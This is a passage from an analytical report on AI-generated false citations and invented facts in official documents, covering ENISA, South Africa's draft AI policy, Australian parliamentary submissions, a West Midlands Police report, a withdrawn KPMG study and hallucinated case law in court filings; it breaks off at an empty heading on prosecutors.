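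Searching for titles would have worked much better. A random sample of ten of the 140 entries would have had about an 84% chance of including at least one of those 23. Deloitte is still responsible for its errors, but the department put its own name on the publication and could have found the problem in 15 minutes. The province would probably have needed a fuller check of its health plan, because a sample of ten is much less likely to include one of four false citations in a long reference list.

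Newfoundland and Labrador's accounting regulator opened an investigation after a resident complained, but concluded in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, rather than Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm, and no member of the regulator had worked on the report. The rules that govern auditors therefore did not apply to it, even though Deloitte is known for auditing.

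### Newfoundland's disclosure clause

Ten days after The Independent's story, the province added provisions on AI to its contract templates. New tender documents and forms followed on 15 January 2026. According to Brake, bidders must now declare and describe "all intended uses" of AI in producing what the government is buying. The province may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, and may require a supplier to restrict or switch off AI functions in the product. Barry Petten, the minister responsible for procurement, said the government could also refuse a proposed use or audit how a supplier had used AI.

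The province already had an AI policy that covered contractors and consultants. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) dates from 17 April 2025, six weeks before the health plan came out, which was probably too late to affect most of the work on the plan. The new clause makes the policy part of each tender and gives officials a declaration to check against the finished product.

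Bidders in Newfoundland would declare their plans for using AI before starting work, so even an honest declaration may be incomplete if employees later decide to use a chatbot. Deloitte's Australian team discussed AI with its client and got permission to use it on the code, but did not mention the chatbots it later used on the citations. The government could find such omissions by using its power to audit suppliers, but it would have to do so before the report is published.

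The clause also doesn't require anyone to look up the references. A supplier could declare that it will use AI to format citations, receive approval and still deliver a report that cites invented books. The clause applies only to suppliers, so it would not have prevented the errors in the Education Accord if, as its authors believe, those errors arose inside the government.

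## False references published by ENISA, South Africa and Australia's parliament

German researchers found faulty footnotes in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and their findings became public in January 2026. In April reporters found invented sources in South Africa's draft policy on AI. Based on the available counts, 5.3% of the references in ENISA's report and at least 9.0% of those in the South African draft were bad. The Guardian found similar errors in at least 39 documents written by others and submitted to Australia's parliament.

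### Faulty footnotes in a threat report

ENISA publishes a yearly survey of cyberattacks. For *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly using open sources. They promised to cite primary sources in footnotes wherever possible, and the report has 492 footnotes. Those in the opening chapters give only a web address, with no title or author, so readers must rely on the link to check a statement.

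Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, of the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany, reviewed the report. Researchers there had become suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive and then because links to the cited sources failed. The magazine Der Spiegel reported the findings, and Ground News (2026) dates the first coverage to 8 January. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong. The researchers also found signs of AI use in a second ENISA report, from November 2025, but heise online gives no count for it.

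A footnote that gives only a web address can fail because the page has moved or closed, because the address is an altered version of a real one, or because the page never existed. Neither heise online nor Tech Policy Press reports how many of the 26 footnotes fall into each group. Sorting them is difficult because they give no titles to search for. The Wayback Machine could at least identify addresses that once worked.

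Heise online describes one faulty link that supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and had the name APT29 in its address. Many security companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and would probably use its own name in the address. A language model may have made up the whole address from likely words. It may instead have altered a correct link to a real source. If an editor had asked it to use one name for each group throughout the text, it could have changed the name inside the link too. This second explanation is conjecture.

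### What ENISA said about AI

ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and "human errors", and said AI had been allowed to make "minor editorial revisions". Heise online's summary says officials admitted to "hallucinated sources", but the statements it quotes don't go that far. osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* adds that ENISA blamed accidental changes to links during AI editing and insisted that the core content was valid. These details are less certain because osna.fm is a minor site, and its article credits the discovery to an "internal investigation" before describing the outside researchers' work.

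A model can break links while editing. It usually rewrites the whole passage, including any web addresses, and one wrong character can make a link fail. If this happened, the original sources were real and ENISA's statements still had support. This explanation fits less well with the researchers' complaint about inconclusive passages, since light editing should not weaken an argument, but people also write such passages without a model's help. Drafts from before and after the editing would show whether the addresses had once been correct.

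Boutemeur and colleagues thanked networks of national officials, incident-response teams and partner organisations for their feedback and "validation". If AI changed the links during final editing, these reviewers may have seen a draft with working links. Dietrich thought ENISA could easily have caught the problem: "All it would have taken was one click." But clicking on one random footnote would have had only about a 1 in 19 chance of hitting a faulty one. Checking 50 would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one, and software could have checked all 492.

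The revised report's change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, which both read "References edited". The log does not list the changed footnotes, give a reason or mention AI. Tech Policy Press reports that the new version corrected "some links", so it is unclear whether ENISA fixed all 26. The footnote numbering still ends at 492, which suggests that ENISA replaced web addresses and kept the footnotes. ENISA had begun editing references before the story was published, perhaps because the researchers or journalists had already contacted it.

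In April 2026 ENISA adopted a policy on AI, and a public version followed. ENISA (2026) does not mention the faulty reports and presents the policy as part of a wider effort to use AI responsibly, but several of its rules address what went wrong:

- A person must verify and proofread every public report before publication, including its references and footnotes.
- Staff must always acknowledge the use of AI in ENISA's work.
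- They must keep their prompts where the agency will use the results.
- They may not copy AI output directly into public documents, even when the tool has only edited or proofread the text.

Staff may still use AI to edit text and proofread final drafts. The policy does not require the human check to come after the last use of AI. If someone checks the footnotes and then has a model proofread the report, the model could alter the links again. The ban on direct copying would prevent this if staff transferred each correction by hand, but few people will do that with a report of almost 90 pages. The rule on prompts may be more useful in practice, because it would let ENISA trace an error to its cause.

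### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and invited comments until 10 June. The Cabinet had already approved the draft on 25 March and 1 April, according to Nozulela (2026). DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the policy would have put South Africa among the few African countries, such as Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia, that have one.

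On 25 April the news site News24 reported that the draft cited invented research. *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a journal article, credits the story to W. Brederode and K. Moser. *Malatsi withdraws SA's draft national AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that News24 called several of the cited academic journals "completely fictitious". If the journals did not exist, the references were easier to expose than those in the US health report, which attributed invented articles to real journals. However, "journals" may have been a loose way of referring to articles.

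Tech Policy Press reports that at least six of the draft's 67 academic citations (9.0%) were false. DLA Piper puts the share at "at least 10%". Seven false citations would make 10.4%, so the firm either rounded up or knew of another one. Looking up all 67 titles at a minute each would have taken just over an hour, and at least 16 days passed between the draft's first Cabinet approval and its publication.

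The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the day after News24's story. He announced this in a statement on X, which the law firm Fasken (2026) reproduced. An internal review had confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources. According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, Malatsi called this "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility.

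Malatsi's statement called the inclusion of AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). This is weaker evidence than Deloitte's admission, because he inferred the cause from the result.

When Malatsi promised to hold those responsible to account, he did not identify who had added the references. Knowing who did would help prevent a repeat, because rules for suppliers would not work if an official had added them.

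Malatsi did not formally withdraw the draft until 12 June, two days after the comment period would have ended. He withdrew it "in its entirety" in a short Government Gazette notice, which ITWeb quotes. The notice covers only the April draft, not the separate policy framework that the department produced in October 2024.

### Comparing the shares

ENISA's and South Africa's figures can be set beside those for two documents from the earlier cases.

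| Document | What the count covers | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health report | Works that did not appear to exist | 7 of 522 references | 1.3% |
| ENISA's threat report | Incorrect footnotes | 26 of 492 footnotes | 5.3% |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Fabricated academic references | At least 6 of 67 academic references | 9.0% |
| Deloitte's Final Report for Australia | Sources the department could not find or thought nonexistent | 23 of 140 entries | 16% |

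The order depends partly on which errors are counted. NOTUS found dozens of other faulty references in the US report, including some with broken links. Adding just 24 of them to the seven missing works would raise the US report's share to 5.9%, above ENISA's. If ENISA's 26 errors were mostly altered links to real pages, its share of fabricated references could be close to zero.

The denominators also differ. South Africa's total of 67 covers only academic citations, while ENISA's 492 footnotes include news stories, company blogs and the agency's own web pages. None of these figures is an estimate for government reports in general.

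### Why ENISA corrected its report and South Africa withdrew its draft

The kind of error explains part of the difference. ENISA could correct an altered link to a real page without changing the evidence. The South African department had cited invented articles, so it would have had to find new evidence for each passage that relied on one, or remove the passage.

Other publishers have nevertheless replaced invented sources, including the Trump administration in its children's health report and Deloitte in its report for Australia. The White House attributed its errors to "formatting issues", while Malatsi rejected a technical explanation. The decision therefore also depended on how seriously the person in charge took the problem.

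Withdrawal was also less disruptive for South Africa, because the document was a draft and no grants or legal duties depended on it yet. Leaving it in place would have meant asking the public to comment for another six weeks on proposals whose evidence was in doubt. ENISA's report described past events, and most of its results came from a set of 4,875 incidents, so withdrawing it because of 26 footnotes would have removed much that was probably sound.

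A quiet correction must have been harder to defend in South Africa because the department was proposing how the country should govern AI. Malatsi said it had failed to meet the standard expected of an institution leading digital policy. ENISA had a similar embarrassment, since its report discussed criminals' use of AI and its job includes advising others on security. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told Der Spiegel that such sloppy work "casts a very bad light on the institution". But ENISA maintained that its content was valid, so it had little reason to withdraw the report.

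### Submissions to Australian inquiries

Committees of Australia's parliament invite written evidence for their inquiries and publish many of the submissions. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that it had searched these submissions for AI errors and found at least 39 documents that summarised scientific research incorrectly or invented references, according to Agence Science-Presse's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). Some of the 39 may therefore cite real studies but misstate their findings.

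The figure is a count of documents, so it cannot be converted into a rate without the number of submissions the Guardian searched. The share would be 3.9% if it searched 1,000 submissions and 0.39% if it searched 10,000. *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) reports that the Senate's inquiry into misinformation on climate and energy alone received 247 written submissions. Even with a total, the result would be a share of submissions, whereas the table above gives shares of references.

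The true number is probably higher than 39, because a search for nonexistent works misses unsupported citations, false statements without references, and submissions that a committee has not published. But matching errors can inflate the count, so 39 is not a firm minimum until a person has checked each apparent match failure.

In 2023 James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, admitted to using Google's chatbot Bard to research a submission about the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, which include Deloitte. Bard had produced many false claims about the firms. Information Age reports that Guthrie and three other academics were named on the submission, and that the group "unreservedly apologised".

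iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that Senator Richard Colbeck told a Senate hearing about a submission that parliament had published online. It was later withdrawn because it contained false AI-generated information about a third party. This may be the same case that Information Age describes, although Information Age refers to a Senate inquiry and Colbeck specified a joint committee, which has members from both houses.

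### What a parliament publishes and what it asserts

Agence Science-Presse's headline misleadingly calls the 39 documents government documents, when anyone can write to an inquiry. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists the submissions to the climate misinformation inquiry. Three of the first 14 came from federal government bodies. The rest came from others, including a university research centre, a coal industry group, conservation groups and a named individual.

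When a parliamentary committee publishes a submission, it shows the public what evidence it received but does not vouch for that evidence. The author remains responsible for every reference, so if a government department's submission cites an invented study, the department has made the false statement, not parliament. If the committee repeats a claim as fact in its own report, it shares responsibility for that claim.

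ENISA and the South African department each published the document as its own work, so each had the authority to correct or withdraw it. A parliamentary committee that corrected a submission would be changing somebody else's evidence, but it can publish a reply beside the submission. The list for the climate inquiry shows two "adverse comment" responses under a submission from Rainforest Reserves Australia, one from the researcher Robert Brulle and one from the Australian Conservation Foundation. These replies show how a person or organisation named in a submission can answer it publicly, but they are not evidence of an AI error, because the list does not give the subject of the dispute.

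This system works only if somebody notices the error. Brulle and the foundation could object because they knew about the submission. If a reference names an invented author, there is no author to object, and a real author may never learn of an article published under their name. Checking every reference would be a large task for committee staff, and Colbeck raised the question of their capacity at the hearing. If each of the 247 climate submissions had 20 references and each title took a minute to look up, checking them all would take about 82 hours.

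The climate inquiry found that some submissions contained fake content generated with AI, according to Downie's summary of its findings. A committee that does not notice such content may pass an invented study on to people who never see the original submission. Agence Science-Presse reports that an Australian professor of regulation and governance told the Guardian of a risk that members of parliament could make decisions based on evidence that does not exist. In its 2024 trial, the Australian financial regulator asked both staff and a language model to summarise submissions. Even an accurate summary by either will include any invented study that the submission relies on.

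## Invented facts in a police report and a KPMG study

In most of the earlier cases, readers could find the errors by looking up a title or following a link. West Midlands Police and the consulting firm KPMG made false statements that checking the references alone could have missed. The police described a football match that never took place. KPMG described how several large organisations used AI, and those organisations said the descriptions were wrong.

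### The match against West Ham

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which police, council officials and others advise on safety at sports grounds, decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend. According to the home secretary's statement to parliament, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the group acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police, and Birmingham City Council formally took the decision on the group's advice.

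After strong public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing. The resulting report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, which oversees policing, that the two clubs had never met. West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day and won 1–0.

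Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, explained in a letter to the committee how the match had got into the report. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, received the result by email and noted it in the plan for the match. On 17 September the intelligence manager repeated it at the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the overall strategy. The silver commander then included it in the written report of 23 October.

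Another officer had already searched the national football policing system and found no reports of Maccabi's visits to Britain. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told the Home Affairs Committee that the club had played in the country but that police had recorded no incidents. The lack of reports therefore suggested that earlier visits had been fairly quiet. Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, asked why the force had not accepted that as its answer.

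A list of fixtures would easily have disproved the report's sentence about West Ham, as would a call to London's Metropolitan Police, who would have policed the match. Guildford told MPs that his force had not called because the information was irrelevant. Maccabi's real matches were more informative. Mann had attended the one at Chelsea, which drew about 3,000 Maccabi supporters, and pointed out that police in London would have a report on it.

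### What the chief constable told parliament

Guildford gave three explanations in six weeks. On 1 December he told the committee that the match was "completely wrong" and came from "social media scraping". When Kohler asked whether the force had done an AI search and copied the result, Guildford replied, "No, not at all."

On 6 January he blamed a Google search and told MPs, "We do not use AI." The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether he meant Google's own AI function, and he said he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable, also denied that the force had used AI.

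The home secretary had meanwhile asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the force's evidence. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that one interviewee from the force gave inspectors a different account, attributing the match to a Copilot search and calling it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned of the search on 9 January. Three days later, he corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee and offered a "profound apology", according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*.

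This is unusually good evidence of AI use because it includes an admission, a date and the job title of the person who ran the search. It does not show why Copilot gave a wrong answer. Copilot may have made up the fixture by generating likely words, or it may have misread a real page about the 2023 competition. The exact question and answer would help to settle which.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that Guildford did not intentionally mislead MPs, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But others in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

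### How much the invented match mattered

The invented match probably had almost no effect on the original ban. When Copilot produced it in September, the police were still planning to admit Maccabi's supporters. They changed their minds after 1 October, when a chief inspector spoke to Dutch commanders about violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Roberts called this conversation the "tipping point". Cooke found that the later report contained additional errors, including the invented match, that were not in the briefing on 16 October, when the group decided on the ban.

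The sentence also gave no reason to ban anyone, since it named an opponent and a date but did not allege any disorder. Guildford's claim that it had "no material impact" on the report is therefore plausible, although the report contained much more damaging errors. Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements, including the match.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match did not take place |
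| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| About 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
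| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One Dutch report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke linked only the West Ham match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It found that AI supplied some of the questionable material in the gold commander's letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The letter stated that people "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. AI may therefore have influenced the ban through these claims, even though the West Ham match did not.

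How far it did so is hard to establish, because the committee does not trace each claim to its source. Guildford had attributed several of the same claims to the Dutch commanders, who disputed the force's account. Nobody recorded the online meeting, and the chief inspector threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. A false claim could have come from Copilot, from a misunderstanding in the meeting, or from both, with each appearing to confirm the other.

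People certainly made some of the errors without AI. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption" by the silver commander about the total needed over several days. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers at the meeting, but about an Israeli national team match in Paris. Mann thought the figure of 500–600 fans came from adding 400 Israelis in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70 who had clashed with taxi drivers.

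The police also had grounds for concern. In early September they received intelligence, which they rated as reliable, about high tension in local communities and calls to protest. Some people were urging others to "arm themselves" before the match. Visiting supporters of Legia Warsaw had caused serious disorder at Villa's stadium in 2023. Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk but concluded that the force had overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters. The intelligence about weapons pointed to a threat against those supporters, and the force played down that threat in its evidence to the group.

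### The official findings and what followed

Cooke attributed the distorted assessment to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. He found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced individual officers. Some material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation had not helped to prepare the report. Cooke warned that these preliminary views might change.

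Better use of the intelligence unit might not have stopped the West Ham error, because the force's intelligence manager had introduced it. Once the match was in the tactical plan, later readers could copy it from a police document and had less reason to ask where the information came from.

Bradley told the Commons in February that the force had been considering Copilot but had not yet authorised its use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026). She found it extraordinary that nobody had checked the information against other sources, whether or not it came from AI. Her committee also criticised the Safety Advisory Group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

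On 14 January, home secretary Shabana Mahmood responded to Cooke's findings by telling parliament that the force had looked only for evidence that supported the ban (Al-Monitor, *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026). Her criticism is overstated for the West Ham match, because the Copilot search took place almost four weeks before the force changed its plans. It may be fair for the Amsterdam claims, but the committee does not say when the query behind them was made. The force apologised and denied any deliberate distortion.

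Mahmood also said she had lost confidence in Guildford, citing "a failure of leadership", according to AP's *UK government urges police official to quit over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. Guildford retired within two days. In March the force's new head confirmed that officers' use of Copilot was still suspended (Police Oracle, 2026).

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against police, opened its own inquiry in January. In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also examining whether Guildford ensured enough scrutiny of the report. None of these allegations has been proved, and the IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone should face a disciplinary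 hearing.

The IOPC's announcement describes the report of 24 October as the basis for the ban. But Cooke's chronology shows that the group had decided on the ban eight days earlier, so the report could only have affected the group's decision to keep it.

### KPMG's study of AI agents

In October 2025 KPMG, a Big Four firm like Deloitte, published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, a study of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. The study described how well-known organisations used AI. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026.

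Four of those organisations told the Financial Times that KPMG's descriptions were wrong, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. They were the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. Their denials are strong evidence, because each organisation knows its own systems better than an outside consultant. An organisation as large as the NHS may not know every tool its staff use, but it seems unlikely that all four were mistaken about projects important enough to appear in a KPMG study.

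To check whether these descriptions were true, someone would have had to read KPMG's sources or ask the organisations, because a search for titles would not have shown it.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, identified the false claims and attributed them to AI hallucinations. It gains publicity and possibly customers whenever it exposes a prominent report, but the organisations' denials don't depend on its software.

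It is less certain that AI caused the errors. Constantin writes that KPMG used AI to help write the study, but presents this as GPTZero's finding. Plausible false details are typical of language models, but a consultant could also have exaggerated a press release or described a small trial as a working system. That might explain why some of the organisations' objections concerned misleading claims as well as untrue ones. KPMG responded by withdrawing the study and investigating. Its drafts and chat logs could show where each claim came from, much as Deloitte's letters did for its report to the Australian government.

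### How chatbots could repeat the study's claims

While KPMG's study was online, a chatbot that searched the web could repeat its false claims without inventing anything new. If a user asked how Swiss Federal Railways used AI agents, the chatbot might find the study, which came from a well-known firm and closely matched the question. It would then reword the relevant passage and link to KPMG.

Accuracy tests can miss this kind of error. Vectara's leaderboard checks whether a summary agrees with its source, and HalluHard checks whether a cited source supports the claim. An answer that accurately repeated KPMG's false description would pass both checks. A user who followed the link would also find the claim there, under KPMG's name.

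Chatbots may keep repeating the study's claims after its withdrawal. Search tools can still find copies, or articles that quoted the study before June 2026. Developers may also have collected its text for training during the eight months it was online, and a model trained on it could repeat a claim without naming KPMG. Someone who then asked a chatbot to check the study could get the same false claim back, which would seem to confirm it.

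## Invented case law in filings, prosecutors' arguments and judges' orders

By October 2026, judges had written about apparent AI hallucinations in more than 2,000 decisions. Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but others worked for large law firms, prosecutors or judges. These errors reached the courts even though legal citations are much easier to check than KPMG's descriptions of UBS and the NHS, which readers would have had to contact those organizations to verify. Each citation names the parties and usually gives a volume and page or a case number, and lawyers have had searchable databases of judgments for decades.

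In common-law countries such as the US and England, courts follow earlier decisions, known as precedents or authorities. Citing a case is therefore a claim about what the law is. A judge who trusts an invented case may apply a rule that no court ever made.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers replied with a brief citing several decisions that supported his case, but Avianca's lawyers could not find them. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. One of them had used ChatGPT for the research, and it had invented the decisions. ChatGPT had also generated the copies they filed.

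Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on 22 June 2023. He found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The penalty was therefore as much for their conduct after Avianca raised the problem as for the original mistake.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the story would hopefully "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes. Two years later Willison (2025) called this assumption naive.

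### What Charlotin's database records

Most published counts come from a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It includes decisions that discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference and in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it, and calls these a "judgment call". The database is not meant to cover every false citation.

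It sorts errors into several types:

- **Fabricated** material includes cases that do not exist.
- **False quotes** are words attributed to a source that does not contain them.
- **Misrepresented** sources are real but do not say what the party claimed, so these are unsupported citations.
- **Outdated advice** includes relying on a real decision that another court has overturned.

A single entry can contain several types of error. Outdated advice cites a real decision that was once good law, so it is not necessarily a hallucination.

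The evidence that AI caused the errors is often weak. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. The AI tool column reads "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in another 145, and only 117 name a tool. "Implied" seems to mean that the court inferred AI use from the errors themselves, which is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence.

Some entries also only loosely count as court findings. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's own reference-checking software found at least two, and the database lists the case with a warning as its outcome. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge traced a nonexistent case to Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and refused to punish the lawyer for an innocent mistake.

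People representing themselves account for most of the US entries.

| Who relied on the material | US entries, October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, including expert witnesses, judges and prosecutors | About 20 | 1% |

The proportions had hardly changed in a year. In data from October 2025, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn found 160 US entries for people representing themselves and 117 for lawyers and other legal staff, so people representing themselves made up 58% of the two groups combined.

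The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the UK, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer, account for 45% of the entries. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

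### Why the growth gives no error rate

Willison counted 116 cases from 12 countries in the database on 25 May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives an estimate of 712 at the end of December, about 90% of them decided that year. The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 for early June. Vaquill counted 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the US.

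| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The number of cases on Charlotin's list tripled between December and October, but the pace of additions did not increase during 2026. Charlotin has been adding an average of about five cases a day, roughly twice as many as in the second half of 2025. A court may decide a case months after someone files the false citation, so the pace of additions doesn't show when the false citations were filed.

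The count of decisions about invented cases depends on how many people use AI for court papers, how often they file its errors, and how often a judge notices and writes about them. The count can therefore rise while the error rate falls. Suppose that in one year people file 10,000 documents written with AI, 1% contain an invented case, and judges issue decisions on half of those, or 50. If people file 40,000 such documents the next year, 0.5% contain an invented case, and judges issue decisions on three-quarters of those, the count rises to 150.

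All three factors have probably changed since 2023. AI use has spread. The leading models now rarely fabricate references, at least in Queen and Zou's test, but cheaper and older ones still do, and people without a lawyer may well be using those. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and readers send Charlotin cases he has missed. Lee expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now and admits to having been wrong. New cases keep appearing, which supports that admission but doesn't show whether an AI-assisted filing is more or less likely to contain an error than in 2023.

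The levelling off in 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Filings may have become more accurate, or judges may have stopped writing about filings with only one false citation. The one person who runs the database may also have reached the limit of how many cases he can add.

Many errors never reach the list. A judge may ignore a citation they cannot find, the parties may settle before anyone checks it, or a tribunal may not publish its decision. The US accounts for 68% of entries partly because many of its court documents are available online, so this share is not evidence that Americans make more of these errors. Calculating a rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of court filings, much as Zhao and colleagues checked references in scientific papers.

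### Which lawyers appear in it

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines the US lawyers more closely. She took the entries up to 7 October 2025 that involved lawyers or paralegals and removed one duplicate and two that concerned people representing themselves, which left 114 cases. She then read the court orders and looked up the size of each firm, sometimes guessing that a lawyer worked alone because the firm had no website. Some cases involved several firms, so her count of firms is 129.

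| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest, such as bankruptcy and probate cases, did not fit this division. Five lawyers appeared more than once, and one of them had four cases in 30 days. Only 34 of the 114 decisions identified the tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Six involved tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from LexisNexis, the two big legal research services.

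Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a small or solo practice that uses ChatGPT while representing a plaintiff. The decisions support her description of firm size, but the ChatGPT claim is weaker because 70% of the decisions did not name a tool. The decisions do not show that small firms make more errors per filing. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so they would make up most of the list even if every lawyer were equally careless. Large firms also have more staff to catch a mistake before filing.

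Small firms may still have a higher rate. Pfefferkorn points to heavy workloads and a lack of support staff, and a lawyer working alone has nobody else to read the draft. Testing this would require knowing how many filings each kind of firm produces and how many of them involve AI.

Large firms have had prominent failures since her data ended. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most expensive firms in the world, apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for a motion that cited nonexistent cases. Letts writes in *AI will hallucinate* that the firm had AI policies, training and oversight.

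In England, a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons researched a point of insolvency law using AI, which produced false text for a real set of rules. The firm made misleading statements in two letters to the court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) notes that courts almost always decide such applications without a hearing, but the judge ordered one because of those statements. Searching for case names would not have exposed the error, because the invented text was attributed to legislation.

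### Penalties for the error and for hiding it

Many entries in the database end in a warning. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction, such as a suspension or a referral to the regulator, and 158 list a monetary amount above $1. The median of these amounts is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include both penalties and orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

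Courts have often punished concealment more heavily than the false citations themselves. In a 2023 Colorado case, a lawyer discovered before a hearing that his filing contained false citations, did not tell the judge and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In 2026 two federal appeals courts, the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, told lawyers that they could have received lighter penalties if they had been more open. The Ninth Circuit suspended the two lawyers in its case from practising before it for six months and ordered each to pay $2,500.

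*Couvrette* is the most useful of these cases for judging how other publishers corrected their reports. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but left in the statements of law that those cases were meant to support. The court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. The White House and Deloitte also kept most of the points that their false references had supported, but they did supply new sources. No judge was overseeing their reports, so nobody could order either of them to explain where the original claims had come from.

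### Nonexistent cases cited by prosecutors

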